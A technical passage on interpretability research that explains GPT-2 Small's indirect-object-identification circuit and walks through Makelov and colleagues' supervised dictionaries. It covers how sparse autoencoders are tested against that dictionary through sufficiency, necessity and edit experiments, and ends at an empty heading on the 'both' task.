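Several dictionaries can score equally well, so testing whether an autoencoder has found the right contents requires activations that researchers already understand from other evidence. GPT-2 Small's solution to the indirect object identification (IOI) task is one of the best-studied cases. Researchers traced it attention head by attention head in 2022, and Makelov and colleagues later used their account to compute a dictionary directly from labelled prompts. They call this a supervised dictionary and judge autoencoders against it. They first had to check the dictionary itself, because a poor reference would make the comparison meaningless.

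### The task and the logit difference

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the IOI task partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names in the prompt, discard the repeated one and output the remaining name.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The standard measure on this task compares the scores of the two names:

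logit difference = logit(IO) − logit(S) = log [P(IO) / P(S)]

In the usual example, IO is Mary and S is John. A logit difference of 3.3 means that the model assigns Mary about 27 times the probability of John. If an intervention lowers the difference to 2.3, Mary is still about 10 times as likely, so the model's top prediction may not change. Measuring the logit difference therefore makes it possible to detect the contribution of a single attention head even when accuracy stays the same.

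Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates and 100 names. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject's name on 99.3% of them, with a mean difference of 3.56. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, since other words can also follow "to".

Makelov and colleagues built their own prompts from 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, each a single token. They used only three templates, so that the names always fall at the same token positions. In one template, two people argue and one then says something to the other. In another, they have fun somewhere and one gives the other an object. The third, in which they are working together and one decides to give the other something, appears only in the test set. On the test set, the model's accuracy was about 91% and the mean logit difference was about 3.3. The correct name had a higher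 logit than the subject's name on about 99% of prompts, so in most of the model's mistakes some third token had the highest logit.

The accuracy figure depends on the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which also uses GPT-2 Small, reports 79.7% on its own version of the task.

### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier token. The head's output is an average of the values, weighted by attention. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of them to a circuit for the IOI task.

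They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. For a given head, they took its output on a similar prompt with three unrelated names and inserted it into the original run, but only along the direct route to one later component. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head was passing information needed for the task to that component.

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the main steps are as follows.

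1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads produce a similar signal by another route. Earlier heads have marked the word "went" as following "John", and the induction heads attend to that word.
2. At the final "to", S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy information about the subject's name and position. The name mover heads use this information in their queries.
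3. The name movers, also at the final "to", attend to the names in the sentence. Their queries steer them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Several experiments support these roles. The name movers gave the indirect object 59% of their attention on average. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover that attended to only one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the S-Inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

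A further experiment separated the two kinds of information that the S-Inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the subject's name, its position or both had changed. A simple sum describes the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. Name is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the indirect object's name. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model favored John about as strongly as it had favored Mary. Position matters more than the name. The duplicate-token and induction heads seem to supply mainly the position signal, since changing only the name in their outputs had less than 8% of the effect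 of patching the S-Inhibition heads.

This account has gaps. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the remaining heads achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they removed all the name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these heads, called backup name movers, to the circuit.

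They then looked for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Using a targeted search, they found groups for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the normal logit difference. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

The supervised dictionary doesn't require a complete circuit. The circuit identifies important places in the model and provides a hypothesis about what the activations there represent. Makelov and colleagues test that hypothesis with the rest of the model running normally, so heads missing from the circuit can still affect the output.

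### One vector for each attribute value

The hypothesis is that IO, S and Pos (the order of the names) each add one vector to an overall mean. For a prompt p,

a(p) ≈ ā + io(p) + s(p) + pos(p)

where a(p) is the activation at one place in the model, ā is its average over all IOI prompts, and the other three vectors depend only on the prompt's IO, S and Pos values. Makelov and colleagues compute each vector from a conditional mean. For Mary as the indirect object, it is

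io_Mary = (average of a over prompts with IO = Mary) − ā

and they compute the vectors for the other names and for the two orders in the same way. No training is involved.

Subtracting averages works if each activation is a constant plus one vector per attribute, and the attributes vary independently. Prompts with Mary as the indirect object then contain the usual mixture of subjects and orders, so their average activation is the constant plus Mary's vector and the average contributions of the other two attributes. The overall mean ā includes the same constant and average contributions, so subtracting it leaves only the difference between Mary's vector and the average indirect object vector. The reconstruction adds ā back, which restores what the subtraction removed.

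The attributes in the IOI data are nearly independent. The only exception is that the two names must differ, so prompts with Mary as the indirect object never have Mary as the subject. With 216 equally common names, the indirect object vector for Mary therefore contains only 1/215 of the subject vector for Mary, with its sign reversed.

Makelov and colleagues used 20,000 prompts to compute a separate dictionary for the query, key, value and output of each of the 26 heads at the relevant tokens, and checked the dictionaries on another 5,000. Unlike an autoencoder's latents, which vary in strength, the vector for Mary is either in the sum or not, and always has the same length. This restriction is reasonable here because the indirect object is either Mary or someone else.

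#### When the vectors vanish

The method also gives a sensible answer if an attribute isn't in the activation, so including an irrelevant attribute does little harm. If the indirect object isn't in the activation, for example, prompts with Mary as the indirect object have the same average activation as all the others, and io_Mary is zero. Makelov and colleagues make this more precise using a theorem by Belrose and colleagues. By this theorem, the conditional means all equal the overall mean exactly when the best linear classifier for the attribute does no better than always making the same guess.

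However, the vectors are also zero if the activation represents the attribute in a way that a linear classifier can't detect. Suppose that one number in the activation is always 0 when the order is ABB (indirect object first), and is 1 or −1 equally often when the order is BAB. Squaring that number would reveal the order perfectly, but its average is 0 in both cases, so the supervised dictionary would contain nothing about the order. A zero vector is therefore evidence that the activation doesn't represent the attribute linearly, but the activation may still contain the information.

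The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With 20,000 prompts, each name is the indirect object about 93 times if all names are equally common. Averaging over 93 prompts leaves noise of about a tenth of the activations' standard deviation, so a vector that should be zero will be small rather than exactly zero.

#### When least squares is needed

Conditional means stop working when attributes overlap. Suppose that a researcher labels each prompt with two combined attributes, the indirect object's name together with the order and the subject's name together with the order. The conditional mean for "Mary, ABB", minus ā, is io_Mary + pos_ABB. The one for "John, ABB" is s_John + pos_ABB. Adding them to reconstruct the activation gives

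io_Mary + s_John + 2 pos_ABB

which counts the order twice.

Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares for such cases, which chooses all the vectors together to minimize the average of ‖a − â‖², where â is the reconstruction. At the minimum, each vector is the average of what the other vectors leave unexplained, so any part they share is counted only once. This objective is close to an autoencoder's, except that the labels determine in advance which vectors are active. For independent attributes, least squares and conditional means give nearly the same result, and they use conditional means, the simpler method, for their main dictionary.

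### Where the tests intervene

Changing a single head often has little effect because other heads do similar work. Makelov and colleagues therefore intervene on whole groups of heads with the same role, which they call cross-sections of the circuit. Information has to pass through these groups to reach the output, and we can predict from the circuit what should happen when a particular attribute changes there. In this table, name movers include backup name movers.

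| Cross-section | Token | Expected effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads | Second "John" | Changing S or Pos lowers the logit difference |
| Values of S-Inhibition heads | Second "John" | Same |
| Outputs of S-Inhibition heads | Final "to" | Same |
| Queries of name movers | Final "to" | Changing Pos directs attention to the wrong name |
| Queries and keys of name movers | Final "to" and the names | Changing S or Pos in both has little effect, because they still match |
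| Outputs of name movers | Final "to" | Changing IO changes the predicted name |

### Sufficiency and necessity

The basic requirement is that the reconstructions preserve what the model needs for the task. Makelov and colleagues replace every activation in a cross-section with its reconstruction â and run the rest of the model. The sufficiency score is

sufficiency = (mean logit difference with â) / (mean logit difference without intervention)

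A score of 1 means that the model does as well as before. But a good score doesn't show that the reconstruction contains all the relevant information, since the part it misses, a − â, might contain a second copy. The necessity test therefore removes the reconstruction and keeps only the error:

a → ā + (a − â)

If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, this should be as damaging as mean ablation, which replaces the activation with ā alone. The score is

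necessity = 1 − |L_error − L_mean| / |L_clean − L_mean|

where L_error, L_mean and L_clean are the mean logit differences with the error kept, under mean ablation and without intervention.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the clean logit difference is 3.3 and mean ablation reduces it to 0.3. If the reconstructions give 3.0, sufficiency is 3.0/3.3, or about 0.91. If keeping only the error gives 0.6, necessity is 1 − 0.3/3.0 = 0.9. If keeping only the error gives 2.1 instead, sufficiency is still 0.91, but necessity falls to 0.4 because the model can do much of the task using information that the dictionary missed.

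As with loss recovered, the meaning of a sufficiency score depends on the baseline. Sufficiency isn't measured against mean ablation, so a dictionary that always returned ā would score 0.09 in this example, and 0.61 at a cross-section where mean ablation reduced the logit difference only to 2.0. Its necessity score would be 0 in both cases, because subtracting the reconstruction ā and adding ā back leaves the activation unchanged. A high sufficiency score is therefore convincing only alongside a high necessity score, or where mean ablation greatly reduces the logit difference.

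In the May 2024 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues describe the supervised dictionaries as quite successful on both tests. Three vectors per activation, plus the mean, were enough to keep most of the model's performance on the task. Both scores are based on averages over prompts, which a few extreme cases could dominate, but Makelov and colleagues report that the logit differences were concentrated near their means.

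The choice of mean also limits what the tests cover. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names because an average over IOI prompts retains the information that some name occurs twice. Makelov and colleagues average over IOI prompts, so ā can contain this information, along with whatever else all the prompts share. The supervised dictionary describes how activations differ between IOI prompts, but it doesn't break down how the model represents that a name is repeated.

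### Editing by vector arithmetic

A dictionary could reconstruct activations well even if its vectors mixed the attributes together, like the dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order. To test whether the vectors separate the attributes, Makelov and colleagues change one attribute at a time. To replace Mary with Alex as the indirect object, they compute

a_edited = a + io_Alex − io_Mary

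The edit should change the indirect object and nothing else. This test is meaningful only where an activation represents several attributes at once. At many places in the circuit, for example, activations represent both S and Pos.

One check uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read each attribute from the activation. After the edit, the IO probe should detect Alex, while the S and Pos probes should give the same answers as before. The probes had high accuracy overall, both for the edited attribute and for the others. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because a linear probe relies largely on differences between conditional means, and the edit adds such a difference.

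Edit accuracy is a better test because it depends on how the rest of the model responds. Makelov and colleagues use activation patching to run the original prompt twice, once with the edited activations and once with activations from a prompt that is identical except that it has Alex in place of Mary. Edit accuracy is how often the two runs predict the same next token. Because the second run uses the model's own activations, the test doesn't assume that the supervised vectors are correct.

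The supervised edits agreed with the real activations more than 80% of the time for IO and Pos in every cross-section where Makelov and colleagues tested them. High agreement for the subject's name, S, is much weaker evidence that the S vectors are right, because making no edit already gave nearly the same agreement. Earlier work on the circuit by Wang and colleagues suggests that this is because changing Pos can reverse the model's preference between the two names, whereas changing S usually doesn't. When they gave the S-Inhibition heads' outputs an unrelated subject name but kept the original position, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45, so the model still strongly preferred the correct name. When they reversed the position and kept the name, it fell to −0.99.

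### Attention scores and head L10H0

By construction, every supervised vector has a clear meaning, since io_Mary is active exactly when the indirect object is Mary. Makelov and colleagues therefore use a harder test of interpretability, which is whether the vectors also explain what happens inside an attention head. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64-dimensional queries and keys, and its attention score is their dot product divided by √64, or 8. Replacing both with their reconstructions gives

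score ≈ (q̄ + io_q + s_q + pos_q) · (k̄ + io_k + s_k + pos_k) / 8

where q̄ and k̄ are the mean query and key. Multiplying this out gives 16 terms, each for one part of the query and one part of the key. If the vectors matched the circuit well, most of the terms between attributes should be close to zero, and the rest should correspond to the steps that Wang and colleagues described.

This is mostly what happened for L10H0 (head 0 in layer 10), a name mover. The S vectors in the query and key interacted at the first mention of the subject, and the Pos vectors interacted at both names. The circuit predicts both effects, since the name movers are supposed to use the subject's name and position to avoid it.

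But the IO vectors in the query and key also had a negative dot product at the indirect object, an interaction that the original account didn't include. This lowers the head's attention to the name it is supposed to copy. L10H0 thus reduces its attention to both names and has to rely on their order to tell them apart. The other two main name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, did not show this effect.

To find out where L10H0 gets the indirect object's name, Makelov and colleagues broke its query down into contributions from earlier heads. The S-Inhibition heads contributed S and Pos information but no significant IO information. The IO information came from L9H6 and L9H9, which have already copied the indirect object's name to the final token one layer earlier, where L10H0 can read it. This breakdown treats the model's normalization step, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, as approximately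 linear. Removing the IO information from L10H0's query changed the logit difference by about 0.5, which is causal evidence that this information matters.

The L10H0 result is some of the best evidence for the supervised dictionary, because the calculation revealed a detail that nobody had built into it. The labels specify which prompts to average, but they don't determine which vectors will interact inside a head. However, the result depends on how the vectors are computed, as other methods gave less sparse and less interpretable patterns.

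### How far the reference is ground truth

Makelov and colleagues took the three attributes from the description of the circuit rather than discovering them by examining activations without labels. Other choices are possible, and the two alternatives they tried show how far the data can determine which attributes to use.

One dictionary has a single vector for each combination of name and order, so the effect of the order could differ from name to name. But its reconstructions were nearly the same as those from independent vectors for name and order.

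The vectors themselves also suggest that the order has much the same effect whatever the name. If the combined vectors merely simulate the independent ones, with half of the order vector in each name's vector, then

io_Mary,ABB − io_Mary,BAB = ½ (pos_ABB − pos_BAB)

and the right-hand side is the same for every name. The cosine similarity between this difference and pos_ABB − pos_BAB should then be 1. For two random directions in 64 dimensions, its typical size would be about 1/8. Makelov and colleagues found significant similarity wherever the activation represents both the name and the order. This supports treating the order as a separate attribute, since the more flexible dictionary had no need to make it one. It doesn't rule out the combined version.

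The alternative was to use the first, second and third names in the sentence as the attributes. The resulting dictionary did not approximate the model's behaviour well, even though these attributes seem just as natural and contain the same information. The third name is always the subject, and whether it matches the first or the second name gives the order.

Suppose, for example, that an activation represents only the order, as a vector P for ABB and −P for BAB. Among prompts whose first name is Mary, the two orders are equally common, so the average is zero. The same is true for every other name in every position, so all the conditional means are zero, and so are the least-squares vectors. The order depends on which two names match, and a sum of separate vectors for the three names can't represent that. Losing the order is a serious failure because GPT-2 Small relies heavily on position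 in this task.

The tests can therefore reject a set of attributes even if it contains all the necessary information, but they can't identify a single correct set. "Ground truth" is too strong a name for the supervised dictionary, though it is reasonable for the activation that the model produces on a changed prompt, which Makelov and colleagues use to judge edits. The dictionary also isn't a strict upper limit, although they call it a skyline. An autoencoder can vary the strength of its latents, so it could in principle do better than the dictionary's fixed-length vectors.

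Makelov and colleagues accept that their choice of attributes could be unfair to an autoencoder that describes the same computation in another way, but they argue that the reference measures usefulness. Someone who wants to control or understand the model on this task will naturally want to change the indirect object's name, so it makes sense to test whether a dictionary allows that with a small edit.

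This answers the objection only in part. The sufficiency and necessity tests don't depend on the attributes when applied to an autoencoder, because they use only its reconstructions. The editing test still does, because the choice of attributes determines which changes count as a single edit, so a dictionary that made some other kind of change easy would get no credit for it.

The method also works only for tasks that researchers already understand well. They have to find suitable attributes without using the autoencoder under test, and Makelov and colleagues say the effort grows with the complexity of the task and the number of attributes. They suggest reducing it by testing only a few attributes at one place in the model, although this covers less of the task.

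Even for IOI, the labels apply only to prompts built from fixed templates. Wang and colleagues went outside these templates by adding a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, so that both names occurred more than once. GPT-2 Small then preferred the subject's name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts, and the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second mention of the indirect object. IO, S and Pos have the same values with or without the extra sentence, so a dictionary based on these three attributes alone could not represent the difference.

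## Editing names and positions: how architecture and training data change the result

Makelov and colleagues used the supervised dictionary as a standard to test whether an autoencoder's latents can change one attribute of an IOI prompt and leave the others alone. Their first autoencoders, in May 2024, did clearly worse than the supervised vectors. Other designs soon came close to matching the supervised vectors, but they were trained only on IOI prompts, and some of the improvement came from choosing autoencoders by how well they supported edits.

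### Patching latents in Pythia-410M

Cunningham and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that sparsity can both help and limit an edit. In their patching experiment on Pythia-410M, they used sparse dictionaries trained on about 7 million activations from general text. They needed fewer changes with these dictionaries than with principal components to move the model's predictions towards those on the changed prompt. Patching more latents brought the predictions closer, but they never matched, and the remaining gap was larger for dictionaries trained with a stronger sparsity penalty.

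The gap follows from the way the edit works. Let x and x* be the activations on the original and changed prompts, and let e and e* be the autoencoder's errors on them. Changing every latent gives

x′ = x + (x̂* − x̂) = x* + (e − e*)

If the two errors were equal, x′ would equal x*, and the model would make the same predictions as on the changed prompt. The gap therefore comes from differences between the prompts that the dictionary doesn't represent, and a stronger penalty makes the dictionary leave out more of them.

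### Sufficiency and necessity

Makelov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at every location in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, using two kinds of data. They trained the task SAEs, which had 1,024 latents, on activations from 20,000 IOI prompts. They trained the full-distribution SAEs, which had 8,192 latents, on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Both kinds first used the basic ReLU design with an L1 penalty, which this literature calls vanilla.

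At each location they chose a task SAE that balanced a low L0 with a high share of the logit difference recovered by its reconstructions, measured against mean ablation. Most of the chosen SAEs had fewer than 25 active latents and recovered more than 80% of the difference. The sufficiency test is harder because it replaces the activations of a whole group of heads at once, so errors from different heads can add up.

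The vanilla task SAEs did fairly well on both sufficiency and necessity. In the May 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues describe the SAEs' approximation as "significantly worse, but not catastrophically bad" compared with the supervised dictionary's. In the 2025 version, they call the task SAEs good at these tests. The supervised dictionary does somewhat better with only three vectors per activation, while the task SAEs used many more latents.

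The full-distribution SAEs were notably worse on both tests. Makelov and colleagues suggest that IOI prompts are better training data for the IOI task. This is plausible because an autoencoder for web text has to represent much more than names, and only some of its latents activate on IOI prompts.

But the two groups differed in more than their training data. Most full-distribution SAEs had between 2 and 12 active latents and recovered only 40% to 90% of the model's loss on OpenWebText, again measured against mean ablation. Between 20% and 90% of their latents were dead. Makelov and colleagues also trained fewer of them, because each took more computation. Some of these SAEs therefore performed poorly even on the kind of text they were trained on, so their failure on IOI prompts is limited evidence against general training data.

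The result also may not carry over to the autoencoders that other researchers use. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the standard public release for GPT-2 Small is a set of autoencoders by Joseph Bloom, each with 24,576 latents. These reconstruct the residual stream, whereas Makelov and colleagues' autoencoders reconstruct the much smaller activations of single heads.

### Choosing which latents to change

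Editing is a stricter test than reconstruction, because latents that mix several attributes can still add up to an accurate activation. With the supervised dictionary, changing Mary to Alex always means removing one known vector and adding another. An autoencoder's latents have no labels, and several of them might represent Mary, each in a different context. Makelov and colleagues therefore search for the best edit separately for each prompt:

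1. Take a source prompt and a target prompt that differ only in the attribute to be changed. Run the model on both and encode the activations.
2. List the latents active on the source prompt, with strengths αᵢ, and those active on the target prompt, with strengths βⱼ.
3. Choose a set R of source latents to remove and a set A of target latents to add, with at most k latents in total, so that the edited activation is as close as possible to the target activation:

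a_edited = a_source − Σ αᵢuᵢ + Σ βⱼuⱼ

Here u is a latent's direction in the dictionary. The first sum is over R and the second over A.

4. Do this for every head in the cross-section, insert all the edited activations together and check whether the model predicts the same token as with the real target activations.

Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. If 25 latents are active on each of two prompts, there are nearly 16 million ways to choose six of the 50. Makelov and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which builds up the edit one latent at a time and may miss the best combination. They compute all the edits before running the model with any of them. When they instead edited each layer in turn, the edits to name movers in layer 9 affected the name movers in layer 10, so repeating the edit there could be wrong.

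This search favors the autoencoder. The search can use different latents for every prompt, so a dictionary with several context-specific latents for Mary isn't at a disadvantage. It also uses the target activation to choose the edit. Success therefore shows that the dictionary contains a small edit that works, but a user without the target activation might not find it.

Makelov and colleagues call this version interpretation-agnostic, since it ignores what the latents seem to mean. Their interpretation-aware version ranks latents by how well they detect a particular attribute value, using the F1 score:

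F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high. To change John to Mary, the procedure removes k/2 latents that are active on the source prompt, choosing those with the highest F1 scores for John as the indirect object. It then adds k/2 latents that are active on the target prompt, choosing those with the highest scores for Mary. This version is closer to what a user would do because it relies on the latents' labels.

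The main comparison uses k = 2, which normally means removing one latent and adding another. The supervised edit also removes one vector and adds another, so both dictionaries are allowed the same number of changes.

### The weight of an edit

Limiting the number of latents an edit can change isn't enough to show that the edit is precise. The source and target prompts differ in only one attribute, so replacing the entire activation with the target's gives the right prediction without separating that attribute from the others. The dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and order could do this with k = 2, by swapping its only active latent for the target's.

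To detect such edits, Makelov and colleagues measure how much of the reconstruction the removed latents account for. Let cᵢ be latent i's strength times its direction, and let r be the sum of these contributions, which is the reconstruction without the constant vector. Then

weight(i) = (cᵢ · r) / ‖r‖²

The weights of all the active latents add up to 1. The magnitude of an edit is the total weight of the latents it removes.

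Suppose three latents contribute (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1) to a two-dimensional activation. They add up to r = (3, 1), so ‖r‖² is 10 and the weights are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1. The third weight is negative because that latent partly cancels the second. Removing only the first latent is an edit of magnitude 0.9, while removing only the second is an edit of magnitude 0.2, although both edits remove a single latent.

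A magnitude of 0.9 can be correct if the attribute accounts for most of the activation, because the edit then has to remove most of it. Makelov and colleagues therefore compare each edit with the supervised edit at the same location. If the supervised edit also removes 0.9, the latent passes, but if it removes only 0.3, the latent probably contains other information.

Negative weights made little difference in practice. About 31% of the weights in the task SAEs were negative, but these averaged only −0.002. A more important limitation is that the formula describes only the reconstruction. An edit with a weight of 1 still leaves in place the autoencoder's error, which may contain information about the old name.

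### The May 2024 results and the frozen decoder

In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues tried editing two, four and six latents with the vanilla task SAEs. The edits could change the order of the names (Pos) and, to a small extent, the indirect object (IO), but they needed more changes than edits with the supervised dictionary. The most successful edits also removed more weight than the supervised ones, though they didn't overwrite the activation completely. This makes it unlikely that the edits failed simply because they were too small.

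Edits to the subject's name (S) were hard to judge, as they were with the supervised dictionary. The exception was in the name movers' queries, where the latents seemed to fail.

Full-distribution SAEs did much worse. Edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, and the weight removed could approach 1. At some locations, even 32 changes weren't enough. If 12 latents are active on each prompt, 24 changes replace them all (12 removed and 12 added), so any remaining information about the old name must be in the autoencoder's error. This would fit the poor results on sufficiency and necessity, although these autoencoders may have had more active latents on IOI prompts than on web text.

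As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed frozen at their random initial values. The encoder could still learn, but the SAEs had to reconstruct the activations from random directions. Edits with these SAEs were much less successful than edits with ordinary task SAEs, so the ordinary ones had learned directions that were useful for the task. The control also shows that training an autoencoder on such a narrow set of prompts isn't enough for it to score well on the test.

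On this test, the frozen task SAEs, which combine random directions with an encoder trained on the task, did about as well as the full-distribution SAEs, whose directions were learned from 250 million activations. The frozen SAEs had the advantage of being trained on IOI prompts, but this is still a poor result for the full-distribution dictionaries, which are supposed to contain the network's own features.

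The control with random directions might do badly partly because it is less sparse, and not only because its directions are worse. It probably needs more active latents to reach a given reconstruction error, so changing two to six of them would alter less of the activation. The control also used the vanilla design, so it doesn't show how well random directions would do in the designs that later succeeded.

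### Gated and TopK autoencoders

The May autoencoders were a weak test of the method's potential because, as their makers acknowledged, they hadn't been tuned extensively. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, then compared vanilla, Gated and TopK designs more systematically and found that Gated and TopK generally did better than vanilla. According to the abstract, the best design, TopK, "can almost match" supervised features in the quality of its edits, though the paper's title claims a full match.

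Makelov and colleagues included Gated and TopK autoencoders in the 2025 version of their paper. With k = 2, vanilla autoencoders were still markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, while Gated and especially TopK autoencoders were competitive with it. The comparison covers edits to the indirect object in the name movers' outputs and edits to the order of the names at five other cross-sections, but not edits to the subject's name.

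Several things had changed since the first experiments:

| | First task SAEs | Later task SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Vanilla | Vanilla, Gated and TopK |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003, with warm-up periods and a final decay |
| Dead latents | Simple reset every 500 passes through the data | More careful reset, twice during training |
| How the researchers chose among them | L0 and logit difference recovered | For vanilla and Gated, how close edited activations came to the targets |

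The choice of autoencoder matters because each location had many candidates. For vanilla and Gated autoencoders, the search covered four strengths of the L1 penalty and 14 checkpoints saved during training, and selected the checkpoint whose edits came closest to the target activations. This is a sensible way to test how well a design can do, but it requires matched pairs of prompts that differ in a known attribute, which a researcher using an autoencoder to discover unknown features wouldn't have.

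Gated autoencoders clearly outperformed vanilla ones trained with the same schedule and penalties and selected by the same method, which is good evidence that the design matters. The gain over the original vanilla results is harder to attribute because the training and the selection method changed together. Makelov reports that even a simple selection method that takes little compute greatly improved on the earlier results. The first assessment of sparse autoencoders therefore depended partly on how well two proxy metrics, L0 and logit difference recovered, identified good autoencoders.

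TopK autoencoders succeeded without being selected for their success at editing. They always had three active latents, and the comparison used only the final checkpoint. They still generally did better than Gated autoencoders, except when editing the indirect object with latents chosen for their apparent meaning. Their success without selection is some of the strongest evidence for sparse autoencoders on the IOI task.

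However, the number three came from the supervised dictionary, which has one active vector for each of the three attributes. The TopK result fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that L0 has a correct value, but researchers already had a good estimate of that value for this task.

All of these successful autoencoders were also trained only on IOI prompts. The 20,000 training prompts differ mainly in the names, the order of those names, and a few objects and places, and most of the features in ordinary text never vary. This makes the attributes much easier to find than they would be among everything else GPT-2 Small represents. The full-distribution SAEs tested on IOI were vanilla, so the results don't show how much a better design would have helped them.

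### Sparsity and recovery as predictors of edit success

The sparsity–fidelity trade-off also appeared in the editing test. With the strongest L1 penalty Makelov and colleagues used, the later autoencoders had about three to four active latents, close to the supervised dictionary's three. With the weakest, they had 20 to 30 and recovered nearly all of the logit difference. Either penalty could be a reasonable choice by the usual measures.

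A follow-up analysis tested whether L0 or logit difference recovered better predicted successful edits. At each location, it ranked 56 checkpoints, 14 from each of four training runs, by both measures and by the distance between edited and target activations, then compared the rankings. Lower L0 was fairly consistently associated with smaller distances. Higher recovery also tended to be, but the relationship was weaker and less regular.

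Logit difference recovered did not reliably predict which autoencoder could edit the attributes the model uses for the IOI task, even though it is a demanding version of the usual fidelity score. It measures the model's performance on the task itself and uses mean ablation as the baseline.

The full-distribution SAEs gave a similar, less formal result. Those with fewer active latents generally did better on the IOI tests, even when they recovered less of the model's loss on OpenWebText.

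The advantage of low L0 is partly mechanical. The weights of the active latents add up to 1, so the average weight is 0.33 with three active latents and 0.04 with 25. Removing one latent can therefore have a much larger effect in a very sparse autoencoder. As a result, a test that allows only two changes will tend to favor low L0, whether or not the latents correspond to the right attributes.

But this can't fully explain why the vanilla autoencoders failed. Allowing more than two changes improved their edits only slightly, and their most successful edits in May had already removed more weight than the supervised ones. Their latents seem to have combined information that the supervised vectors keep separate.

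The analysis also measured success by distance in activation space. The search for an edit minimizes the same distance, but edit accuracy depends on the model's predictions, and errors of equal length can affect those predictions very differently. The 56 checkpoints also weren't independent, since each run contributed 14 of them, some from the first few passes through the data. Longer training might produce both low L0 and good edits. The result is good evidence against relying on logit difference recovered, but weaker evidence that L0 predicts useful edits in general.

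*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 1,024 latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 9 for 2,000 IOI prompts with 16 names. The autoencoder explains 99.8% of the variance, but it uses an average of 87.3 active latents, far more than the task has attributes. If these latents contributed equally, each would have a weight of about 0.01, and exchanging two would hardly change the activation.

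The latents don't contribute equally. For every name, at least one latent had a mean strength of 30 to 52 when that name was the indirect object and at most 7 when it was the subject. These latents might have enough weight to support a small edit, but neither their selectivity nor the explained variance establishes this. The residual stream also contains more information than a single head's output, so more than three active latents may be appropriate there.

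### Editing with latents that have a clear meaning

If latents match the attributes, the ones with the clearest meanings should also be the best ones to change. For the vanilla task SAEs, choosing latents by their F1 scores worked nearly as well as searching for the closest edit, though neither worked very well. The gap was larger for the better designs. Makelov and colleagues found that Gated and TopK autoencoders were more competitive when the search could ignore the latents' apparent meanings, so the best small edit sometimes used latents that nobody would have chosen from their labels.

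They also tested the interpretable latents as a group. In the vanilla task SAEs, keeping only latents with an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance on the task, and removing those latents caused much of the performance loss that mean ablation caused.

In a related experiment on the name movers' outputs, the researchers set every latent above a threshold for clarity of meaning to the strength it had on a prompt with a different indirect object. With a threshold of 0.6, the model usually predicted the new name. With 0.7 or 0.8, it did so much less often, so the latents with the clearest meanings were often not enough to change the answer. But when the researchers kept only the latents above 0.8 at their original strengths and changed all the others, the model still predicted the original name.

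This is a better result for interpretability than the two-latent edits alone suggest, since the latents with recognizable meanings mostly have the expected effect. But many latents may be above the threshold, and changing them all is much less precise than swapping one vector for another.

Edits using full-distribution SAEs again required changing many latents. Makelov and colleagues tried exchanging between 8 and 64 interpretable latents, and the edits that worked often removed far more weight than the supervised ones. Evidently, a latent can be active on the right prompts and still work poorly for changing the model's answer.

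### The greater-than task

To see whether the editing test works outside IOI, Makelov and colleagues applied it to another task whose circuit earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2 Small. The prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17", with starting years from 1701 to 1720. In this example, the model should continue with a number greater than 12. Makelov and colleagues trained vanilla task SAEs on the outputs of seven attention heads and used the latents to change the starting year.

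Swapping as few as two latents gave the same prediction as the real counterfactual activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. So the vanilla design can support small edits on another task, even though it did badly on IOI. The autoencoders used an L1 coefficient of 5.0. In the later IOI experiments, this was the strongest setting and left only about three to four latents active.

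The test is easier than IOI in two respects. Makelov and colleagues score it as a binary classification, which is less demanding than matching one particular token. More importantly, they edit only the starting year, and little else varies between prompts apart from the noun. An edit that replaced everything in the heads' outputs would also score well, because there is hardly any other information to preserve. The 90% result shows that a few latents carry most of the information about the year that the model needs, but the test barely measures whether the dictionary can separate attributes.

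### The "both" task

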